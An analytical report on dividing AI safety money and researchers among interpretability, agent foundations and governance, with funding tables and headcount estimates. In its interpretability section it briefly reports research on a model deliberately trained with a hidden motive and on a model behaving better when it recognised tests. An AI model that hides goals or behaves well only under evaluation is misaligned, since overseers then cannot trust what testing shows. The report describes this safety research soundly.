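# Dividing money and researchers between interpretability, agent foundations and governance work on AI risk

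## The three lines of work and who divides resources between them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. Money and skilled people are scarce in the field, so someone has to choose where they go. A foundation with $10 million to grant, or a mathematician with ten free years, could choose interpretability, agent foundations or governance work. Interpretability examines the inside of trained AI models. Agent foundations is a mathematical theory of agents and goals, and governance work tries to change what states and companies do with AI. Each has its own theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work would reduce risk.

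### Interpretability

Developers give a modern AI model its abilities through a training process that sets a very large number of numerical parameters, and they mostly cannot explain how the resulting model works. Interpretability research explains a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings, and its mechanistic branch looks for the computations that produce the behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test for understanding a model's decision-making, which is whether knowledge of its mechanisms lets researchers predict its behaviour or do something else useful, such as control it. The paper describes reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. Even the first step is hard, because a single artificial neuron tends to respond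 to several kinds of thing.

Interpretability researchers spend their working day mostly on quick experiments at a computer. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, splits a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. During exploration, researchers may not yet have a question, and they run many small experiments to find one. Later they test a hypothesis, for instance that a chat model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn.

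Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is a typical product of interpretability research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to read activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes between input and output. It trained one copy of Claude to turn an activation into a passage of English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that passage alone, with the goal of matching the original as closely as possible. Anthropic then tested the tool on a model it had deliberately given a hidden motive. An auditor using the tool found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, without access to the training data that had planted it. Without the tool, the figure was under 3 percent, even with other interpretability methods available. This is a real gain, but from a low base and in an artificial setting. The English passages sometimes contain invented details,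 so Anthropic tries to confirm the findings by other methods.

Researchers disagree about how interpretability should reduce risk. The more ambitious aim is to reverse engineer a model almost completely, so that a developer could check its computation for dangerous plans before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the DeepMind team has moved away from this aim because progress was disappointing and most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps. The team now starts from a safety problem that current models already show and uses the simplest internal tool that works. Its leading example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero because the model had become much better at telling tests from real use. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction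 in the activations that tracked this ability and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of research agendas, describes this approach as a way to turn skill with model internals quickly into tools for monitoring and control, which then catch problems such as hidden goals. Under either approach, a finding lowers the risk only if a company then retrains the model, restricts it or holds it back.

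### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, trust and decisions are. Its practitioners want results that hold for systems far more capable than today's. Alex Altair, who works in the area, writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he spends his days reading mathematics books, pacing about thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He says he runs no experiments because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and current models do not show the phenomenon he studies.

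Agent foundations work produces definitions, theorems and sharper statements of problems. Its best-known document is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. One topic in the agenda is logical uncertainty, or how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not had time to prove. In 2016 MIRI's researchers proposed an answer called logical induction, a procedure that assigns these probabilities and improves them as it computes. Another topic is Vingean reflection, or how an agent can trust a successor whose reasoning it cannot follow in detail. MIRI justified its emphasis on theory by arguing that little was known about the design of future superintelligent systems, so basic concepts were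 most likely to carry over to them. *What's next for the field of agent foundations* uses the name more broadly, for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend).

The theory of change is that if researchers can say exactly what makes a system an agent, they may be able to prove which kinds of agent stay safe as they grow more capable, and engineers can then build those kinds. In the earlier *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair compares the hoped-for theory to Newton's mechanics. Altair also argues that other sciences learn by building prototypes and watching them fail, but there may be only one chance to get very powerful AI right. Most of the case rests on this argument.

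Researchers disagree about whether agency can have a neat theory at all. Altair's model is computation, which Alan Turing defined mathematically without running experiments. One critic, replying to *Agent foundations*, argues that computation may be a rare exception, since most intuitive ideas have resisted being formalized, and that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. The critic also asks why anyone should trust a theory of agents that explains nothing about humans or current AI models, when both are available for study. A second reader replies that most experiments come to nothing too, and that some of science's most valuable concepts came from thought alone. Someone who finds the critic persuasive will put few resources into agent foundations, however neglected it is.

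### Governance work

Governance work includes research, policy advice, standards, advocacy and diplomacy that change how people develop and use AI. Someone in this field might work out how a bill should define the models it covers and brief a legislator's staff. Others draft technical standards, study how inspectors could check compliance with a treaty, or campaign in public.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a typical product of governance work. Sixteen companies signed these voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for risk. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force that August, is another product of governance work, and it carries legal penalties.

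The usual theory of change for governance work starts from competition. A company that spends months on safety tests while its rivals release products may fall behind, so each company has a reason to do less safety work than it would like. A rule that binds all of them reduces that disadvantage. For this to work, someone has to find a sensible rule, a government or a group of companies has to adopt it, and someone has to enforce it. Good analysis doesn't guarantee adoption or enforcement. Pause or coordination work, the part of governance work that aims to slow, limit or halt frontier AI development by agreement or law, is also based on the idea that extra time is valuable. The value of that time depends partly on what researchers and institutions would do with it, so the case for a pause depends partly on the prospects of interpretability and agent foundations.

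### What the split leaves out

A large part of AI safety work falls outside all three. Training methods shape a model's behaviour directly, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has separate entries for tests of autonomy, of knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction, and of whether models can tell they are being tested. Safeguards are layers around a finished model, such as classifiers and monitors that block harmful output. According to the same review, the theory behind them is that enough hardened layers can prevent harm even when the underlying model has weaknesses. Security work protects the model itself from theft. A funder who compares only interpretability, agent foundations and governance could pick the best of the three and still miss a better use of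 the money.

The boundaries between the three lines of work are also loose. Researchers used an interpretability tool to repair an evaluation in the Sonnet 4.5 work, and Nanda and colleagues say that much of what they now propose is not mechanistic interpretability. Two people sorting the same grants could therefore get different totals for each line.

### Who decides, and over what

Philanthropic funders control grants, which can support academics, non-profits and advocates, including people who want AI companies to stop what they are doing. The best known of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

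AI companies control salaries, computing power and access to their own models. Access matters most for interpretability, since an outside group cannot examine a closed model's activations unless the company grants access. Outsiders mostly study models whose parameters are public, and Anthropic released versions of its tool for several of those.

Governments fund research and can make law, so they are both a source of money and the main audience for governance work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, funds research and also tests models. Investors buy shares in start-ups such as Goodfire, an interpretability company, and expect a return. This favours work that can become a product over work that is hard to sell, such as a theorem about trust between agents.

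Researchers decide how to spend their time, and they do not always follow their own view of what the field needs. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair writes that one more person would do more good by slowing AI development than by joining his field. He stayed in theory because he is best at it.

No one sets the overall split. It results from all these choices, so it can shift without anyone intending it to. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) describes an early example. Total spending roughly doubled in 2016, but budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20 percent. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had started small technical projects, and Google DeepMind was hiring. Farquhar thought strategy probably grew more slowly because it is easier to specify and improve a path into technical work than one into strategy and policy.

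### Terms for comparing the options

Farquhar estimated that Google DeepMind's technical safety group had between three and four full-time equivalents (FTEs) at the end of 2016. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people working half-time count as one FTE.

The average return is the good done so far divided by the resources spent. The marginal return is the good that the next dollar or researcher would do. Suppose ten grants to one line of work have produced five useful results, all from the first four grants. The average is one result for every two grants, but the recent record suggests that an eleventh would bring much less. Nanda and colleagues are making a claim about marginal return when they urge interpretability researchers toward concrete safety tasks. They think the next person would do more good there than in ambitious reverse engineering, without calling that work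 useless.

Diminishing returns means each additional unit of resources adds less than the one before. The first engineer to join a group of theorists may greatly expand what the group can test, while the sixth may be waiting for the same computers as the other five. The pattern can fail at the start, because a researcher with no colleagues or data may achieve almost nothing until a second and third arrive.

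Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or the person. Several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI around 2016. Farquhar noted that this raised measured spending significantly, because companies pay far more, but may have changed the field's output less. The impact of such a hire is what the researcher achieves at the company minus what they would have achieved at the old job. Farquhar acknowledged, though, that a researcher might be ten times more valuable inside DeepMind.

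Funders often screen a cause by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Research on how inspectors could verify a pause in AI development, for example, is important if a pause would avert a catastrophe, and neglected if it receives few resources compared with what it could use. But if no major government would sign a pause agreement under any conditions, the research is not tractable, and its importance and neglectedness do not make up for that. Neglectedness suggests a high marginal return, because the best opportunities may still be open, but it can also mean that competent people considered the work and decided against it.

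### How the three lines grew

The earliest work was on theory and strategy. By Farquhar's count, almost all AI safety work in 2014 took place at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects. Together they spent $1.75 million that year. Total spending in the field rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area. These figures are rough because they leave out mainstream computer science and near-term AI policy, and they rely on a loose estimate of $300,000 a year for each company researcher. The field's direction was also changing. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared the same year, with an agenda closer to ordinary machine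 learning. In early 2017, Farquhar still rated MIRI's agenda the largest coherent research project.

Work on trained networks grew quickly from about 2020, as large language models made it likely that the systems to worry about would be neural networks. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, said in an interview with Nanda that mechanistic interpretability had grown from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. Governance work expanded after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Britain held the first international AI safety summit a year later, and Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test models. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. That year MIRI, where agent foundations began, shifted from technical research to communications and policy.

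## Counting the money

One funder now expects to commit more than 150 times as much in a single year as Farquhar estimated the whole field spent in 2016. Comparing the three lines of work requires a table of what each receives, and public records are good enough to make a rough version. Building it requires collecting the funders' totals, removing money that appears twice, choosing a year for each grant, and assigning each grant to a line of work. Every step affects the result, but the assignment of grants affects it most.

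### The largest funder

The best-known totals come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These sums cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Fieldbuilding means enlarging the field, for example by training people and running events. The description does not mention policy, which Coefficient also funds. In 2025 it recommended $11.5 million over two years for a think tank on AI policy and standards, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The $1 billion may therefore exclude much of Coefficient's governance funding and include a good deal of work that is neither interpretability nor agent foundations.

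There are several figures for Coefficient's AI giving in 2025, and they measure different things. The lowest, $157 million, appears in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and covers only technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024. If "technical AI safety" means the same in both documents, more than half of the $351 million went to security and fieldbuilding. The highest, $409 million, comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, added up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more widely ($85 million).

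The published lists also lag behind the decisions. By the autumn of 2026 the two funds' lists showed about $287 million for the year, less than Coefficient had committed in August alone. They did not include a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Totals for past years can also change. The catastrophic-risk fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in the autumn of 2026, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. Figures cited from these lists should therefore include the date they were retrieved.

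Forecasts are even less reliable. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but six months later it was on course to nearly triple.

### The other funders

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, covers the rest of the philanthropic field. The evidence for the 2026 figures is very uneven, so the table below gives the basis for each.

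| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Funder's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Funder's upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Funder's plan; over $60M raised by August |
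| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Funder's expectation; results unpublished |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | about $7M | about $33M | Mostly extrapolations and estimates |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from about 72 percent to 54 percent, but that drop depends heavily on sums that nobody has yet documented as paid. The 2026 figure for Longview, which mainly advises large donors, is an example of how uncertain these sums can be. An earlier estimate was $350 million, based on doubling the growth in Longview's reported total over half a year. The current $200 million is the target from the hiring page.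 Macroscopic's $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and other causes, so its AI giving will probably be lower.

Much more money may become available. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, annual American philanthropy would rise by about $40 billion across all causes. This money doesn't count as present spending, but the prospect of it helps explain why Coefficient is trying to build organisations that could absorb more money.

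### Duplicates, pledges and multi-year grants

Funders often give to other funders, so adding their totals can count the same money twice. Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. If BlueDot passes some of that money to a person changing careers, it appears in both organisations' totals. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* corrected for this in earlier data by subtracting Open Philanthropy's transfers to the Long-Term Future Fund, a maker of small grants, from Open Philanthropy's total before adding the two. Those transfers made up about half the fund's income. Manifund leaves the overlaps in and says they should not substantially change the overall picture.

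Recipients' announcements are another source of double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, but these funders' totals already include their contributions. A table should consistently count money either where it leaves the original donor or where someone finally spends it.

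Even after this correction, there are fewer independent sources of money than funders. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Jaan Tallinn, an investor, gave the other $34 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons. These are separate gifts, not duplicates, but if either man changed his mind, it would affect several rows at once.

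The amount a funder pledges can also differ from the amount it pays. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had paid this money. Recipients sometimes have to return money they have received, as many recent grantees of FTX's charitable fund did after the cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022.

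Multi-year grants distort comparisons between years. Coefficient's latest support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is $68 million over three years. Its latest for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is more than $70 million over two. Counting both grants in the year Coefficient decided on them puts at least $138 million into 2026. Spreading them evenly over their terms gives about $58 million a year. The first method shows what funders are deciding now, and the second shows what organisations can spend. The choice matters most for governance, where one early grant dominates. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy centre at Georgetown University. Counting it all in 2019 makes funding that year look unusually high, although the grant paid for five years of work.

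### Splitting the total by line

Few funders sort their grants into interpretability, agent foundations and governance, so others have to classify them. One public dataset classifies $763.6 million in itemised grants from 2005 to June 2026. It assigns $326.1 million to fieldbuilding, $96.7 million to evaluations and $1.04 million, or about 0.14 percent of the total, to interpretability.

The dataset also compares money with research papers. It uses keyword searches to count the preprints on each topic, then computes

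gap = (papers on the topic ÷ dollars for the topic) ÷ (papers in the field ÷ dollars in the field).

A topic with a gap of 1 produces papers at the field's average rate per dollar. Interpretability has a gap of about 37. Papers matching its search terms rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while its recorded grants stayed very small. Agent foundations and governance have gaps below 1, meaning they received more money than their paper counts would predict.

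The figure depends almost entirely on what the dataset leaves out, so it can't show that interpretability is short of money. Goodfire, the interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in one investment round, which the dataset lists separately from grants. Adding it would multiply interpretability's money by 49 and cut the gap from 37 to about 0.75, if the field's average stayed the same. Interpretability would then have slightly too much money for its papers instead of far too little.

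Even the grant data is incomplete. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a research group, $2.6 million for interpretability research in November 2023. That grant alone is two and a half times the dataset's total for interpretability. General-support grants are also hard to divide by subject. FAR.AI, for example, has published work on interpretability and on making models robust to attack, and it is now starting a governance division. Outsiders can't tell how much of its $30 million pays for each.

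The gap is just as doubtful for governance. A policy researcher may spend a year on briefings and draft standards that never appear as preprints, so a low paper count is weak evidence of low output. The label "agent foundations" is newer than much of the work it covers, and a keyword search misses papers that don't use it.

*Announcing Trace* introduced Manifund's broader database in August 2026 with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, and the total had reached $3.5 billion by November. This is more than four times the itemised total in the older dataset, partly because Trace includes estimates for funders that do not report their grants. However, Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some may be wrong. Trace is therefore more useful for finding grants than for working out each line's share.

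### Company, government and investor money

Company payrolls are the largest gap in the record for interpretability, since the salaries of the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind never appear as grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* suggests a way to estimate the missing sum:

company spending = safety researchers × average salary × 2.

The overview's factor of 2 covers taxes, benefits, offices and computing, and is based on the tax returns of two non-profits. The method gave an estimate of about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture. That estimate is now badly out of date, since it assumed 10 to 40 safety staff at Anthropic when the whole company had 164 employees. According to the overview, it was probably too low even then, because companies spend far more on computing than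 non-profits do. The method still works, but it needs current headcounts, and it covers all safety research rather than interpretability alone.

Governments account for about $339 million of the dataset's $763.6 million. Most of this is announced budgets for whole programmes, not payments. Canada's, for example, is 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The dataset lists Britain's first £100 million for what became the AI Security Institute under fieldbuilding, and most other national institutes under evaluations. These institutes test models and advise ministers, so part of their money could reasonably count as governance. Some government money could also count as interpretability. AI Forge, a joint programme of two American research agencies, funds work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance under one heading, with awards of about $1.5 million each.

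Company money sometimes reaches researchers through governments. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute set up. The contribution took the fund past £27 million, or about $34 million. Counting the whole fund as government money and OpenAI's share as company money would count that share twice. Gifts of computing are hard to compare with cash. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing worth $250 million over five years, by its own valuation, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The recipients cannot spend it on salaries.

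Investors had put about $268 million into safety start-ups in the rounds the dataset lists, mostly into companies that sell protection against attacks on AI systems. Philanthropists also invest. Coefficient plans to put money into for-profit AI companies and donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy grantees may want to regulate. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, held Anthropic shares worth an estimated $500 million and moved them into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. The value of those shares does not count as spending on Anthropic's interpretability research.

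### Advocacy and pause work

Spending by advocacy groups is hard to count because their reserves can be far larger than their annual budgets. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, received a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million in 2021. Counting the whole gift as governance spending would make governance look better funded than all the other areas combined. In 2025 the institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million, about 1 percent of the gift. That figure excludes spending on its own staff and campaigns, so its actual governance spending lies somewhere between the two sums.

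MIRI is also hard to classify because its focus has changed. The dataset lists its budget as about $7.5 million a year. Much of its spending before it turned to policy in 2024 would belong under agent foundations, and most of its spending since then would belong under governance. Unless someone checks what an organisation currently does, a table will count money spent on advocacy as money for theory.

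Funders' own categories are little help in sorting grants by type of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 2026 round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, although Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. The Packard Foundation gave $450,000 in two grants to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", so someone searching for grants labelled as coordination work would miss both.

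It is also unclear what counts as advocacy. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley organisation close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. This is governance work if the purpose is to change what voters and legislators demand, but not if it is to keep the public informed.

### Ten grants under two rules

Ten grants of $10 million or more from Coefficient or its predecessor show how much classification matters. The size and rough purpose of each are public, but the ten are not a random sample. A strict rule counts a grant toward interpretability, agent foundations or governance only if the recipient works mainly in that field. A loose rule counts it toward whichever field its results would most directly serve. Under either rule, a grant can fall outside all three.

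| Recipient and year | Amount | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, 2026 | $160M | Other | Agent foundations |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | $70M | Other | Other |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $68M | Other | Governance |
| CSET, 2019 | $55M | Governance | Governance |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | $36M | Other | Other |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30M | Other | Other |
| BlueDot Impact, 2025 | $25.6M | Other | Other |
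| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025 | $11.5M | Governance | Governance |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2021 | $11M | Other | Agent foundations |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, 2026 | $10M | Other | Agent foundations |

The total is $477 million. Under the strict rule, governance receives 14 percent and agent foundations receives nothing. Under the loose rule, governance receives 28 percent and agent foundations 38 percent. Interpretability receives nothing under either rule.

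Both rules are defensible. Epoch AI studies trends and does not lobby, but policymakers are an obvious audience for its data. The Center for Human-Compatible AI studies how machines could learn what people value, which partly overlaps with the theory of agents. How Resolution is classified matters most, because it accounts for 34 percent of the money. A funder who thinks agent foundations is neglected should therefore first decide whether rigorous alignment research like Resolution's counts as part of it.

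### Ranges by line

One way to handle this uncertainty is to give a minimum and a maximum, as *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) did for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its minimum for AI, $28.2 million, counted only organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI. Its maximum, $30.6 million, added every organisation that might have received its grant for AI work. The range is narrow because the only question was whether an organisation worked on AI at all.

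Dividing AI work into lines produces much wider ranges. The table below applies the same method to publicly identified money from all years up to November 2026. It combines grants, announced budgets and one investment round, and counts multi-year grants in full. The high figures use the loosest reasonable classification, so they are not upper limits on actual spending.

| Line of work | Low | High | What the low figure counts | What the high figure adds | Main omissions |
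|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1M | $54M | Itemised grants in the dataset | EleutherAI grant; Goodfire's investment round | Company payrolls; general-support grants |
| Agent foundations | $0.2M | $235M | A small 2026 fund for research on agents that accept correction | Resolution; Tsimerman's institute; Center for Human-Compatible AI; the Alignment Project; two 2021 gifts to MIRI | Most grants to individual theorists; MIRI's other income |
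| Governance, including pause work | $101M | $387M | CSET; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; the dataset's other governance money for 2018 and 2020–2023 | Epoch AI; Future of Life Institute's 2025 grants; the journalism programme; five government institutes | Advocacy groups' own budgets; most policy grants since 2023 |

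## Counting the researchers and what they publish

Lists of grants leave out people on company payrolls, so counting people gives different results from counting money. In the fullest public count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

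### How the count works

McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, and the training programme MATS shared its data with him. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). He based his estimates for the AI companies partly on their research agendas and papers. He gave each organisation one category, such as interpretability or advocacy.

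McAleese's first version had 620 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical ones. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, a technical research organisation, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30, and the corrected technical list adds up to 604. He also raised his non-technical total to 500, but the organisations he lists still add up to 489.

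The sums in this table are arithmetic from his lists, not totals that he published.

| Line of work | FTEs | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic 40; Goodfire 29; Transluce 15; David Bau's university group 12; Timaeus 8; five smaller groups 18 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research 5; CORAL 2; Orthogonal 1 |
| Pause and related advocacy | 35 | PauseAI 20; ControlAI 10; MIRI 5 |
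| Other non-technical work | 454 | European AI Office 50; Centre for the Governance of AI 40; 40 others |
| Other technical work | 474 | Britain's AI Security Institute 50; METR, which tests AI models, 31; many others |

Agent foundations has 8 FTEs. Counting MIRI's 10 researchers would bring the total to 18, but McAleese marks that group as closed in 2024, the year MIRI turned to policy. The 35 advocates make up only 7 percent of the non-technical total. Including the Future of Life Institute would add 10 more.

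The interpretability figure is imprecise because McAleese assigned each organisation to only one category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability researchers, although *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 13 safety teams at the company, only one of which is called Interpretability. Google DeepMind (30 FTEs), OpenAI (15) and EleutherAI (5) also do interpretability research, but none of their FTEs are included because McAleese put them in other categories. Removing Anthropic would lower the total to 82 FTEs, while keeping it and adding everyone at the other three would raise the total to 172. The true number for the organisations on his list is probably between these two totals.

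### Growth or better counting

By McAleese's estimates, the technical field doubled in three years and the non-technical field grew fivefold. Some of the non-technical growth is real, since organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 195 of the 489 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office and 25 governance staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. But organisations that already existed in 2022 account for the other 294, and he estimated only 100 for the whole category that year. Either those organisations almost tripled in size or the earlier estimate missed many people.

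McAleese's figures for earlier years are inflated because he assumes that each organisation has always had its current number of staff. For example, he counts 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. His total for 2015 is about 50 technical FTEs, but a reader who was in the field then remembers at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower, so his estimate that technical staff grew 21 percent a year may be too low.

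### Objections to the headcount

McAleese's lists contain about 15 interpretability researchers for each person in agent foundations, and about four non-technical staff for each interpretability researcher. Readers have pointed out several gaps and errors in the lists, and correcting them would change these ratios.

The list omits many academics who work on AI safety but don't belong to an organisation that uses the label. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI raised this objection, and also put the centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, not the 10 listed. Counting more academics would probably increase interpretability's lead over agent foundations, since interpretability fits into a machine learning department more easily than the theory of agents does. The effect on the ratio of interpretability to governance is harder to predict. Another reader noted that social scientists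 have produced a very large literature on AI governance, and most of those researchers are missing from the list too.

The technical list also omits many Chinese groups, including some that call their work AI safety. Its one clear Chinese entry is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The non-technical list has at least three Chinese organisations, with 23 FTEs in total. Adding the missing laboratories would therefore raise the ratio of technical to governance staff, but the increase in interpretability staff would depend on what those laboratories study.

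The numbers for AI companies are probably too low as well. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese tried to count only full-time safety teams, and he noted that many other employees may contribute some of their time. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of five large AI companies, but even 4 percent of a company with 3,000 employees would be 120 people, almost as many as the whole interpretability total. Better company figures would probably raise the interpretability count relative to agent foundations, which companies have less reason to fund. They would also add some governance staff, since the non-technical list includes teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

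The governance figure may be too high because some institutes study AI ethics and society in general. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but a researcher there guessed that a quarter of them work on the risks of transformative AI. The same researcher expected a similar problem with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15. Reducing both to a quarter would lower the non-technical total from 489 to 459 and hardly change its ratio to interpretability.

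A stricter definition of governance makes a bigger difference. Only 302 of the 489 FTEs work at organisations that McAleese labels "governance" or "advocacy". Most of the others are at research institutes, and some are at the funder Open Philanthropy. Using 302 would reduce the ratio from four governance staff per interpretability researcher to about two and a half. But 302 is too low, because it leaves out the policy centre CSET, which he labels "research".

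Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since his 2022 count, and inferred that he might still be missing a third to a half of the technical field, which would put the true total at roughly 900 to 1,200. Part of the rise came from his new assumption about past staffing, which weakens that inference. The ratios between lines of work would stay the same if he had missed an equal share of each. Agent foundations is the least likely to fit that pattern, because finding four more independent theorists would increase its count by half.

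### Counting by research agenda

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates FTEs by research agenda, in wide ranges, so it can divide a company's staff among several kinds of work. Reverse engineering has 100 to 200 FTEs, and the entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which covers the approach the DeepMind team now favours, has 30 to 60. The 14 interpretability agendas total 384 to 934 FTEs. Eight agendas in theory, including work on how an agent could modify itself without changing its goals, total 14 to 73. The review also lists eight people under the entry "Agent foundations" but gives no FTE estimate for it.

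These sums count some people more than once because, as the review's *Methodology* explains, the same people and work can appear under several agendas. Neel Nanda is listed under five of the 14 interpretability agendas. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and the same range of FTEs. The ten include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to do interpretability research full-time. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, although they asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

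The review's lowest total for interpretability, 384 FTEs, is three times McAleese's, more likely because his list misses many people in universities and companies than because of duplicates alone. Duplicates would have to make up two thirds of the 384 FTEs to explain the gap. The two sources agree much better on proportions. Interpretability outnumbers agent foundations by 15 to 1 in McAleese's list, and it outnumbers theory by 27 to 1 in the review's low totals and 13 to 1 in its high ones. The review excludes policy, so it can't provide a similar check on governance.

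The size of the whole field also depends heavily on definitions. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, almost as many as on McAleese's entire technical list. Most of these people work in the teams that turn a raw model into a product, and whether their work counts as safety research is a matter of judgement.

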